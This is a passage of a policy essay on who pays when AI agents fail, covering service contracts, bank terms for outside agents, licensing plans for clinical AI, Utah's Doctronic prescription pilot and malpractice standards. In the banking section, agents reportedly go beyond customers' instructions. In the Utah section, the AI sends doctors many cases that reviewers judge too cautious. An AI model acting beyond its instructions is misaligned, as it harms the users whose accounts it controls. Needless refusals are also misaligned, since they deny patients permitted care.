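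The 36% figure has limits too. Patents measure invention rather than safety, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous. If inventors moved from implants to other devices, the comparison would exaggerate the loss. The shock was also unusually severe because the manufacturer was bankrupt and its supplier was rich. An earlier study of American manufacturers by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found more product innovation where liability costs were moderate and less where they were very high.

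Neither the aircraft study nor the implant study measured how hard companies looked for hidden faults. A direct test would compare developers' spending on testing before and after a change in liability, and the EU is about to make such a change. Outsiders would find it hard to see the effects on testing, because companies seldom publish what they spend looking for faults or what they find.

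## Service contracts: promises, disclaimers and liability caps

A customer who loses only money has no claim under the EU directive and has to rely mainly on what the agent's developer promised. The two sides can agree in advance who will test the agent and who pays if it fails. Their contract can be far more precise than a statute, but it can also leave the customer with almost nothing to claim.

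### What each term does

The prescription agent's subscription agreement could contain any of these terms.

| Term | What it does | The timeout fault |
|---|---|---|
| Performance promise | Commits the developer to a result that someone can measure | Covered if the promise mentions fresh results or failed tools |
| Service credit | Refunds part of the fee when the service falls short | Refunds the price of a renewal, whatever happened to the patient |
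| Warranty | Promises that a statement about the software is true | Broken if the developer stated that the agent checks dates |
| Disclaimer | Removes promises that the law would otherwise add | Leaves the clinic with only the written promises |
| Liability cap | Limits what one side can recover from the other | Limits the clinic's claim, but not the patient's |
| Indemnity | Makes one side pay claims that outsiders bring against the other | Can move the cost of a patient's claim in either direction |
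| Audit right | Lets the customer inspect records or run its own tests | Exposes the fault if the auditor checks the date of each result |
| Duty to report incidents | Makes the developer tell customers about failures | Does nothing until the developer notices |
| Arbitration clause | Sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court | Can stop other clinics from hearing about a complaint |

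The value of a performance promise depends on what it measures. The prescription agent would easily meet an availability promise, because it keeps working when the laboratory doesn't respond. A promise to complete 98% of renewals without human help would be worse, because an agent that stopped after each timeout would score lower than one that continued with an old result.

An indemnity directly changes how much of the harm the developer pays for. In the earlier example, ten of the 100 injured patients win $50,000 each, and the developer and the clinics split the $0.5m equally. If the developer indemnifies the clinics, it pays the whole $0.5m, or 10% of the harm. At that share, repairing a known fault costs the developer no more than leaving it.

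Suppose, though, that each clinic pays $20,000 a year and the contract caps the clinic's claims against the developer at one year's fees. A clinic that owes a patient $25,000 can then recover only $20,000. The developer's total falls to $0.45m, so it does not fix the fault. If the clinics instead indemnify the developer, the developer's share falls to zero for as long as the clinics can pay.

### Charging for the breach and not the injury

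Contract has one advantage over the rules that apply after an injury: the parties can agree on a payment for failures that might lead to one. The laboratory tool times out once in 200 renewals, so 2 million renewals produce 10,000 timeouts but only 100 injuries. The developer could promise that the agent will stop whenever a laboratory request fails, and agree to pay a fixed sum each time it continues, even if no patient falls ill.

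The size of the payment determines what the developer does. The figures below assume that clinics notice every breach and that the developer still expects to pay $0.25m to injured patients.

| Payment for each breach | Total for 10,000 breaches | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| $2, a refund of the fee | $20,000 | Neither tests nor repairs |
| $25 | $0.25m | Finds repair as cheap as leaving a known fault |
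| $46 | $0.46m | Finds the $0.05m test aimed at timeouts just worth buying |
| $192 | $1.92m | Finds the $0.4m broad test just worth buying |

An ordinary service credit therefore gives the developer almost no reason to test, while a payment of about 100 times the fee would make even the broad test worthwhile. If clinics noticed only half the breaches, each payment would have to double. The developer usually keeps the records of what its agent did, so a clinic would also want the contract to count a missing record as a breach.

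Customers can learn something about quality from such a promise. At $200 for each breach, a developer that has never tested faces a 30% chance of owing $2m, which adds 30 cents to the cost of each renewal. For a developer whose broad test found nothing, the chance is about 8% and the added cost is 8 cents. The tested developer can therefore charge less for the guarantee, and clinics can compare prices without understanding the software. This works only if the developer could pay the $2m.

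In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that software enforce some terms before any harm occurs. A registry would tie each agent to a person or company that answers for it, and a program would check the agent's proposed actions against machine-readable legal terms. A term about the age of laboratory results could then block a bad renewal, whereas an ordinary contract would only make someone pay for it afterwards. But a developer that hasn't anticipated a problem, such as a timeout, will not write a term to cover it.

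### Customers who can check and leave

A single large customer can give a developer enough reason to run the broad test. Suppose a hospital group has a three-year contract worth $2.4m to the developer, with a right to compare the agent's renewals with laboratory records and to cancel if it finds a serious fault. If the group checks 500 renewals, there is a 92% chance that they include a timeout, as worked out earlier. A developer that left the fault undiscovered would therefore expect to lose about $2.2m from the contract, on top of the $0.25m it expects to pay patients. The total of about $2.45m exceeds the $2.17m at which the broad test pays for itself.

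A small clinic could run the same check in about 17 hours, at two minutes per renewal, and would have the same chance of finding a timeout. But a clinic that pays $20,000 a year brings the developer only $60,000 over three years, so the developer would not spend $400,000 on a test to keep it. For the test to be worth buying, about 35 such clinics would have to share an audit and be ready to leave together. They would also need a safer agent to switch to and a way to recognise it.

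A right to cancel can create another knowledge penalty. If a developer must report every fault it finds, and each report lets customers leave, it has a reason not to look for faults. The parties can avoid this by agreeing, for example, that a clinic cannot cancel over a fault that the developer found, reported within five days and repaired within 30, but can cancel at once over a fault that the clinic had to find for itself.

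### When the people at risk signed nothing

Even a contract carefully negotiated by two well-informed companies can fail to protect the prescription agent's patients, who have no say in it. Between them, the developer and the clinics expect to pay injured patients $0.5m, or 10% of the harm. An indemnity or a cap changes how they split that amount but doesn't increase it. If both care only about money, their cheapest joint option is to skip the test and leave the fault in place.

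They would agree to the broad test only if clinics cared about more than damages. Avoiding the injuries would have to be worth a further $1.67m to the clinics, or about $17,000 per injury. Many doctors would value a patient's health at more than that, and clinics also have reputations to protect. But a clinic can act on these concerns only if it suspects a fault.

People outside the contract can still sue. Blycha and colleagues note that in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. The applicant had not bought the software. A liability cap between an employer and its supplier would not limit such a claim, although an indemnity might determine which company paid it.

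### A cap meets a claim of gross negligence

Liability caps matter most when the customer has lost only money, because the contract may then be the customer's only good claim. If a company pays $20,000 a year for an agent that handles invoices, and the agent sends $1m to the wrong accounts, a cap of one year's fees limits the developer's liability to 2% of that amount.

The dispute between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike, a security company, has similar proportions. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It later explained that one part of its software was built to take 21 inputs, while another part supplied only 20. The mismatch had been there since February, but the company's tests and earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. The July update was the first to make the software try. CrowdStrike's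 software was not an AI agent, but its fault was latent, like the timeout fault, and tests missed both because they never created the conditions that triggered them.

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500m. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of that sum. Delta sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024 and claimed gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care. Georgia courts generally do not let a contract term protect a company from liability for gross negligence.

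In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims for gross negligence and computer trespass to go ahead. She pointed to Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer. At that stage she had to take Delta's allegations as true, so she did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent or whether Delta could recover more than the cap.

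The exception for gross negligence gives a supplier a reason to do some testing, but not much. A developer that tested its agent on a few hundred ordinary renewals would have taken at least slight care, so it would probably keep its liability cap even if none of those tests included a timeout. If the developer of the invoice agent had found the fault and released the agent anyway, a court might well call that gross negligence, which would raise the developer's liability from $20,000 to $1m. The prospect of higher liability should make a developer repair any fault it finds, but it also makes finding one riskier.

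United Airlines has been arguing with an insurer over its losses from the same outage. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that the insurer refuses to pay, saying third parties have already compensated United in full. A customer that recovers its money elsewhere has less reason to challenge its supplier's liability cap, or to ask in court how the supplier tested its software.

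### Banks and their customers' agents

Consumers have much less room to negotiate than an airline, and American banks showed in late 2026 how quickly a company can shift risk onto consumers. Customers had begun giving AI agents their banking passwords. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that several large banks had trouble telling these agents from human customers, and that some had seen agents ring call centres or take steps that appeared to go beyond the customer's instructions. Morgan Stanley, which had started to block outside agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

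JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). He also warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers who give agents access, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers*. That report relies on a post on X, but JPMorgan's policy is consistent with it. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that JPMorgan and Bank of America both announced in October that customers would be responsible for what outside agents did.

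Citi, PNC and Citizens followed in November. Under Citi's new terms, a customer who gives an outside AI tool access to an account is responsible for what happens through that tool, even if criminals hack it. The banks say they will not reverse transactions that an automated assistant started, even if the assistant made a mistake. Wells Fargo also told customers they were responsible for what their agents did with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

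One reasonable argument for these terms is that a bank didn't build the outside agent, can't test it and may not know it is there. If the bank had to refund every mistake, the agent's developer would have less reason to prevent them. But the customer can't test the agent either, so the terms would improve testing only if customers recovered their losses from the developer or chose agents by how safe they are.

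Customers may find it hard to recover much from providers. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on how agency law applies to AI, observes that providers often limit users' claims with arbitration clauses, bans on class actions and liability caps.

If a contract caps liability at one year's fees, a customer who pays $240 a year for an agent and loses $5,000 through it would recover less than 5% of the loss.

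Bans on class actions matter most when a fault causes many people small losses. If an agent costs each of 10,000 customers $40, the total is $400,000, but hardly anyone will go to arbitration over $40. Because the hearings are private, customers are also less likely to learn that others had the same problem. The developer can then expect to pay for almost none of the harm, even though its terms never exclude liability outright.

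Citi treats its own agents differently. Inteligencia points out that customers can use them without taking on the added liability. A customer's risk on the same transfer therefore depends on whose software makes it. This gives Citi more reason to test the agents it controls. It also gives customers a reason to prefer Citi's agents to a competitor's, however safe the competitor's are.

The banks have another commercial interest in restricting agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that the banks have told regulators agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. An agent that did this well would cost a bank money even if it made no mistakes. Bank of America says that it is restricting agents while it works out who should be liable for payments that AI authorises, and that a person should approve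 money leaving an account.

Limiting what an agent can do may protect customers better than any contract term about who pays for losses. Mills reports that most banks let agents see an account but not act on it, or are moving towards this. According to Hong, the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but the customer has to approve each trade and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. A hidden fault in such an assistant can still produce bad advice, but it can't take money out of the account.

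### Air Canada's chatbot

A company that deploys its own AI system has a weaker argument for passing the risk to customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Another page on the site said the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

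A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation over its chatbot's statements and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada also relied on its fare conditions, but it didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

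The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a better-drafted disclaimer might have changed the result. But it puts the loss on the company that chose the chatbot and could have checked its answers against the published policy. A deployer in that position would normally have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover the money.

Moffatt also had an unusually easy case to prove, with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer to compare with the airline's policy.

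### The case for contract and the limits on unfair terms

Supporters of using contracts can point to their speed. Between 13 October and 24 November 2026, at least six American banks announced or tightened their rules on outside agents, while the AI Act's duties for medical devices will not start until August 2028. Contracts can also fit the task. A clinic and a developer can agree on 90 days for one drug's laboratory results and 30 for another's, whereas a legislator would have to write a much more general rule. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce relies on contract to divide most liability within the supply chain, which is often sensible between companies of similar strength.

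The banks' new terms are also good evidence for the critics. The banks used their ability to change terms quickly to protect themselves, and customers could either accept the changes or stop using their agents. Gardhouse and colleagues' warning about software providers that push risk onto users applies here too. A price can't reflect a fault the buyer doesn't know about, so an agent with a hidden fault may simply look cheaper.

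The law limits what a company can put in its terms. For example, the EU bans companies from contracting out of product liability. Bank of America acknowledged such limits when it warned that customers could be responsible for an agent's activity "subject to applicable consumer protections", as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*. It is unsettled how far those protections apply when the customer willingly gave the agent the password. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether the banks are unfairly trying to hold customers liable.

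A government can also act without relying on a customer's contract. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use, so a liability cap or arbitration clause in those terms would not ordinarily bind it.

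Striking out an unfair term raises the amount a developer may have to pay after something goes wrong, but it does not add a promise that the agent will stop when a tool fails, or give a clinic the right to inspect the agent's records. Customers get these terms only if they ask for them, which a small clinic may not know to do.

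## Licensing: examination, supervised practice and permitted tasks

Licensing spares customers some of the work of checking competence themselves. The state examines doctors before they may practise, so patients don't have to negotiate for basic care such as checking the date on a laboratory result. Several groups want to extend this arrangement to clinical AI, and Utah has begun to test a similar one.

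### The parts of a licence

A professional licence lets its holder do work that the law forbids to everyone else. To get one, an American doctor completes an accredited degree, passes the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and treats patients under supervision, usually as a hospital resident. A state board grants the licence, renews it if the doctor keeps up with training, and can suspend or revoke it.

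A licence also sets a scope of practice, the tasks its holder may perform. Some US states, for example, let nurse practitioners prescribe only under an agreement with a doctor. Hospitals then decide which procedures each clinician may perform on their premises.

Each part of licensing is weak on its own. An examination covers hundreds of topics but involves no real patients, and supervised practice involves too few patients to include every rare problem. Restricting the permitted tasks limits the harm from whatever both have missed, and regulators can revoke a licence if failings appear years later.

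### Three plans for licensing clinical AI

Bressman and colleagues base each part of their plan on the human licence. According to Penn LDI's summary, an AI system would pass technical tests for each task and then complete a supervised pilot, or "residency", in an accredited health system. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Hospitals could withdraw local permission, and the developer would rerun updated tests every year. A board could put the system on probation, require a software patch or revoke the licence. The FDA could still assess systems before sale, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states.

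Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reports that developers would hold this licence for the base model. That could leave a gap in the prescription example, where the fault is in the agent developer's code. The base model could pass every test and work safely in another company's agent. The residency might reveal the fault, but only if it covered the finished agent with its tools.

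*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes a licence for AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman told Penn LDI in an interview that the system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the USMLE and on any relevant specialist examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. It would get a licence only after that, for defined tasks in that setting, renewable every year or two. In a rural clinic, for example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe alone.

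Congress would create a federal office to run this scheme, and the office's decisions would bind the states. Bergman criticises federal review of AI models before release because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The timeout fault supports this view, since the fault arises only when a developer connects a model to a laboratory.

The most detailed text is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that wants faster deployment. ALEC, a group of mostly conservative state legislators, posted a version titled *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft for its members to debate.

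Under this bill, a company would hold the licence. Class A covers clinical services that don't rely on FDA clearance, and Class B covers software that the FDA has cleared. Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. Each licence also has a level of autonomy:

- L0, for tools that are exempt but whose makers want a licence anyway
- L1, for advice in critical or urgent cases
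- L2, for action under human supervision
- L3, for acting alone

The prescription agent would need L3, in Class A or B. Its licence would be provisional at first, normally for two years. To get a full licence, the company would have to show results at least as good as those of a reasonably prudent human clinician in the same specialty. If the state missed its deadline for a decision, usually 90 days, the company would automatically get a temporary licence once it swore that it met the minimum requirements.

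One provision would help expose hidden faults by requiring the company to report near misses, malfunctions and data errors that materially affect decisions about patients, even if nobody was harmed. For the prescription agent, the company could end up reporting 10,000 outdated results instead of 100 injuries.

Other provisions work against this. The bill presumes that AI services are allowed unless somebody identifies a specific risk and backs it with data, and nobody has data on a latent fault. The company must keep a copy of every version of its software for two years so that investigators can replay a decision, but the August text exempts third-party language models that the company cannot access. The earlier *AI Medical Services Act*, also from the Cicero Institute, had no such exemption. That Act also gave an independent board the power to grant and revoke licences, whereas the new bill's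 board advises a state official and can block new restrictions.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what holds the licence | The developer, for the base model | One AI system in one setting | The company that runs the service |
| What examiners test | Each competence, then a supervised pilot | Human examinations at the median score, then supervised clinic work | Results in a provisional period, against those of human clinicians |
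| Who is liable | Clinician and institution for restricted or high-risk use, and the developer as autonomy grows | The institution that deploys the system carries "real responsibility" | The licensed company, with a cap on some damages at first |

The last row matters most for testing. If the supervising clinician and institution pay for mistakes in high-risk tasks, the developer pays the smallest share of the harm where mistakes are most dangerous. The Cicero bill would make the licensed company liable and require it to carry insurance, giving $3m in total as an example. A developer with $1m of its own could then pay for up to $4m of harm. During the provisional period, the bill would cap damages for losses such as pain unless the company was grossly negligent or reckless. That exception adds a knowledge penalty.

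### The editorial's objections

*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025) is an editorial that *JAMA Internal Medicine* published alongside the Bressman paper. It welcomes the flexibility of licensing but leaves several problems open. Someone, probably a central regulator, would still have to assess each model's particular dangers before release. Liability for errors remains unresolved, and medical boards may not be able to develop enough AI expertise.

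The proposals partly address this. Bressman and colleagues would keep the FDA's role before sale and tie liability to autonomy. Bergman and colleagues would have a federal office judge competence, so state boards would not need to.

Neither answer addresses the editorial's assumption that AI errors are comparable to human gaps in knowledge and lapses in judgement. The timeout fault is neither of these. A doctor who rings the laboratory knows when nobody has replied, and medical training would not improve that ability.

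### What supervised cases can reveal

If an agent fails once in 20,000 cases, 1,000 supervised cases have about a 5% chance of including a failure, so the agent would probably pass the supervised period. Supervisors would need to review about 60,000 cases to have a 95% chance of catching the failure. At two minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours, roughly a doctor's working year.

An agent with a clean record could also still injure many patients. Under the statistical rule of three, after n cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean cases, that upper limit is about one in 333, which would mean about 6,000 injured patients over 2 million prescription renewals.

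Supervisors do much better if they look for the cause instead of waiting for an injury. The laboratory tool times out once in 200 renewals, so a review of about 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one timeout. If reviewers notice only one outdated result in ten, they need to review about 6,000 to have the same chance of noticing one. If their screen leaves out the date, they could review any number of renewals without seeing the fault.

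A licensing board would therefore find more hidden faults by specifying what reviewers see than by adding cases. It could also require a test that forces each tool to time out, which would expose this fault on the first day.

### Examinations made for people

An examination tests only a sample of what a candidate knows, but someone who answers a few hundred medical questions well probably knows a great deal that the examination didn't cover, because people learn medicine in connected pieces. A study by John Norcini and colleagues (2014) supports this. It compared the licensing scores of doctors who had trained abroad with the outcomes of about 61,000 hospital stays under their care in Pennsylvania. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, a 20-point higher score on the clinical-knowledge step, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 4% lower risk of death.

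Passing an examination is much weaker evidence of competence for software than for people. Examiners don't test skills that every human candidate has, such as noticing that a test result is two years old. They also supply the facts in the question. A USMLE question states the patient's kidney function, so it doesn't test what an agent does when a laboratory request fails. The prescription agent could answer every question about kidney disease correctly and still have the timeout fault.

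High scores no longer separate good systems from bad ones. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2 answered 86.5% of a standard set of USMLE-style questions correctly, while humans needed roughly 60% to pass. A rule requiring a median score would exclude few of today's leading models.

High test scores also do not guarantee good results in use. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people. The language models they tested, all from 2024, identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when working alone. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using any method they chose. Newer models may do better, but the gap came from the conversation between person and model, which the written test did not include.

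An examination can still rule out a system that knows too little medicine. To find faults like the timeout, examiners would need to include cases that nobody would set for a doctor, such as an empty reply from the laboratory, two records with the same name, or a result in the wrong unit.

### The same fault in every copy

Suppose 400 doctors each handle 5,000 renewals a year, and 30% of them have a habit as dangerous as the timeout fault. Those 120 doctors injure about 30 patients a year. If copies of one agent handle the same 2 million renewals, and the agent has a 30% chance of containing the fault, the expected number of injuries is also about 30. But the actual number is likely to be either zero or about 100, because either every copy has the fault or none does.

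Removing one careless doctor's licence prevents an injury every four years, while suspending the agent's licence prevents all the injuries it would cause. But suspension also leaves clinics with 2 million renewals and nobody to do them. A board may hesitate to do that on weak evidence, and a developer that expects it to hesitate has less reason to fear suspension.

Using copies of one agent also makes errors easier to find and fix. A doctor who injures one patient in four years will probably never see the pattern, and neither will the board. The agent's 10,000 timeouts a year are recorded in one place, and one repair reaches every clinic. A licence could require the developer to pool those records and search them for patterns.

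Updates make a licence less reliable. A doctor's habits change slowly, but if a supplier replaced the agent's language model after 60,000 supervised cases, the results would apply to software no longer in use. With yearly retests, patients could be exposed to an untested model for up to a year.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has promised one company, Doctronic, that it will not enforce some licensing rules, but it has not licensed an AI system. A 2024 state law allows such waivers for experiments. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the document is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, for up to 12 more.

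Doctronic's AI may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a patient on a drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Federal law is also an obstacle, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, recent illness and whether the patient has had the right monitoring tests. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The medicines it can renew include metformin and the blood thinner apixaban, both of which can become dangerous when the kidneys fail.

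Doctronic could have a similar timeout problem when it checks the database. The protocol passes a case to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription, but its rule for that step doesn't mention what happens if the database fails to respond. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records.

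Doctors review the system's work in three phases. The table below shows the chance that each phase would include the prescription agent's fault, assuming one renewal per patient.

| Phase | What doctors review | Chance of including a timeout (1 in 200) | Chance of including an injury (1 in 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients, before the renewal goes out | 71% | 1% |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients, afterwards | 99% | 5% |
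| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | 92% for every 500 reviewed | 2% for every 500 reviewed |

The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In 97% of cases, either the first or a second doctor found the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of those decisions were too cautious. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as reviewing a 10% sample, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement.

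These figures suggest that the system handles ordinary renewals about as its reviewers would. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic's doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they would tend to approve a decision based on outdated information. A fault that harms one patient in 20,000 would also be hard to spot among renewals where doctors disagree 3% of the time for other reasons.

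Utah's measures of success could favour such a fault. The agreement's benchmarks include the share of requests the AI approves and the share that reach the pharmacy, and both fall when a system stops after a tool fails. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

In a spring 2026 update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. An outside team had found weaknesses by deliberately attacking the system, but the office thought the weaknesses were unlikely to harm typical users.

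In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to stop the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The two sides have since formed a working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

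Doctronic's founders argue that patients who go without medicine face a greater danger. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, they attribute 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medication. The company estimates that only about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription, and some of that is cost. The pilot has not yet measured whether its patients take their drugs more reliably.

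The waiver protects Doctronic from the licensing authority but leaves patients free to sue. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company has the responsibility a signing doctor would have.

Utah has gone ahead regardless. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) reports pilots by three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and the signing on of two large health systems.

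### Permission to prescribe and bans on posing as a professional

A federal bill would go further than Utah's waiver. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber under federal law if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. The bill sets no examination or supervised period of its own. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

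Other states have moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Nevada passed a similar law that year. Since January 2026 California has banned AI developers from using titles or phrases that suggest a chatbot holds a health-care licence. Pennsylvania has taken action over a chatbot that posed as a doctor.

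An official can easily prove a false claim to a licence using only the conversation and the register of licence holders, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. But a developer can comply by changing what its chatbot calls itself, which is easy and doesn't reveal any faults in the chatbot. The Illinois ban prevents harm from hidden faults in AI therapists by keeping them all off the market, including any that would have helped people.

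Most states forbid practising law without a licence. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that a program for drafting wills and contracts broke that rule. The legislature responded by exempting software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and did not require anyone to test it. Advertising law has come closer to requiring tests. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of never checking whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The company paid $193,000 to settle.

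### Whether licensing raises quality

Economists have studied licensing for decades, with mixed results. The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from midwifery. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives at the time had no formal training, so even a basic requirement could remove dangerous practitioners.

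Stricter rules seem to add less when people are already well trained. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) examined the dental records of 464 new Air Force recruits who had grown up in states where dental licensing was more or less strict. Recruits from the stricter states did not have healthier teeth, but dentists in those states charged more. The recruits were young and fit enough to enlist, so the study provides little evidence about difficult dental work.

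Evidence on scope of practice is more relevant to prescriptions. Kleiner and three co-authors (2016) studied states that changed how freely nurse practitioners could prescribe. Tighter limits raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16% but had no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. This supports giving competent newcomers more tasks, but a prescribing fault that injured one patient in 20,000 would not show up in infant deaths.

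Customers may take little notice of licences. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied a website where Americans hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. Customers responded to prices and reviews but hardly at all to whether someone had a licence. Where licensing was stricter, prices were higher but customers were no more satisfied.

Today's market for clinical AI resembles early midwifery in that quality varies widely and buyers can't easily judge it. Licensing could remove the worst products. But the midwifery laws worked by excluding people who lacked basic skills, which leading language models already have. None of these studies measured whether licensing led anyone to look for rare faults in competent practitioners.

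## Malpractice, discipline and insurance: how professions learn from errors

Professions also catch faults after their members have qualified. Patients sue, boards investigate complaints, and insurers work out which mistakes cost them most. Any of these processes can expose a fault that an entrance exam missed, but only if someone notices the harm and reports it.

### What a patient has to prove

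A malpractice claim has five parts, and the patient must establish all of them.

| Part | What the patient must show | The timeout fault |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed the patient care | Clear for the clinic, uncertain for the agent developer |
| Standard of care | What a competent professional would have done | Waited for a fresh result, according to an expert witness |
| Breach | The defendant did less than that | The agent used an old result, if its log recorded the timeout |
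| Causation | Proper care would have prevented the injury | A fresh result would have changed the decision |
| Damage | The patient suffered harm | Illness, lost earnings or death |

Patients can win a malpractice claim only if the error injured them, which rules out nearly every case. The prescription agent relies on an old result in 10,000 of its 2 million renewals but injures only 100 patients. The other 9,900 have no claim, although the agent treated them just as carelessly.

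The first part, duty, usually falls on a human. ZwillGen describes an adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed clients but can exercise almost no judgement over any of them. A patient may still sue a clinician in that position, and the developer then pays less.

### Whose conduct sets the standard

The legal scholar Claudia Haupt asks in *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* what standard of care should apply to AI, especially once a system diagnoses better than doctors. A court could compare the agent with a competent human or with similar software, or it could hold the developer to the standard expected of an engineer.

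If the court compares each renewal with what a competent prescriber would have done, the agent fails whenever it uses an old result without saying so, however much testing its developer did. For mistakes that no competent human would make, this standard works much like strict liability, so the developer has a reason to look even for faults that nobody has thought of.

Comparing averages has the opposite effect. If human prescribers injure one patient in 10,000 renewals and the agent injures one in 20,000, the agent's developer would owe nothing for 100 injuries that a $0.5m repair would have prevented. It would also have no legal reason to keep testing once its agent was safer than the average prescriber.

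Comparing the agent with other renewal agents would help the patient only if most of them stop after a timeout. Developers would have a reason to catch up with their rivals but not to find a fault that all their agents share, as may well happen when they build on the same few models.

If the court judges the developer as an engineer, it asks which tests a competent engineer would have run. On the earlier figures, skipping the $0.05m test for timeouts would count as careless. This standard makes developers run the tests that good engineers already know about, but gives them no reason to invent better ones. Comparing each of the agent's decisions with a human's gives developers the strongest reason to look for better tests, but it also makes them pay for some mistakes that no affordable test would have caught.

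### When a whole industry tests too little

In ordinary negligence cases, following common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two American tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

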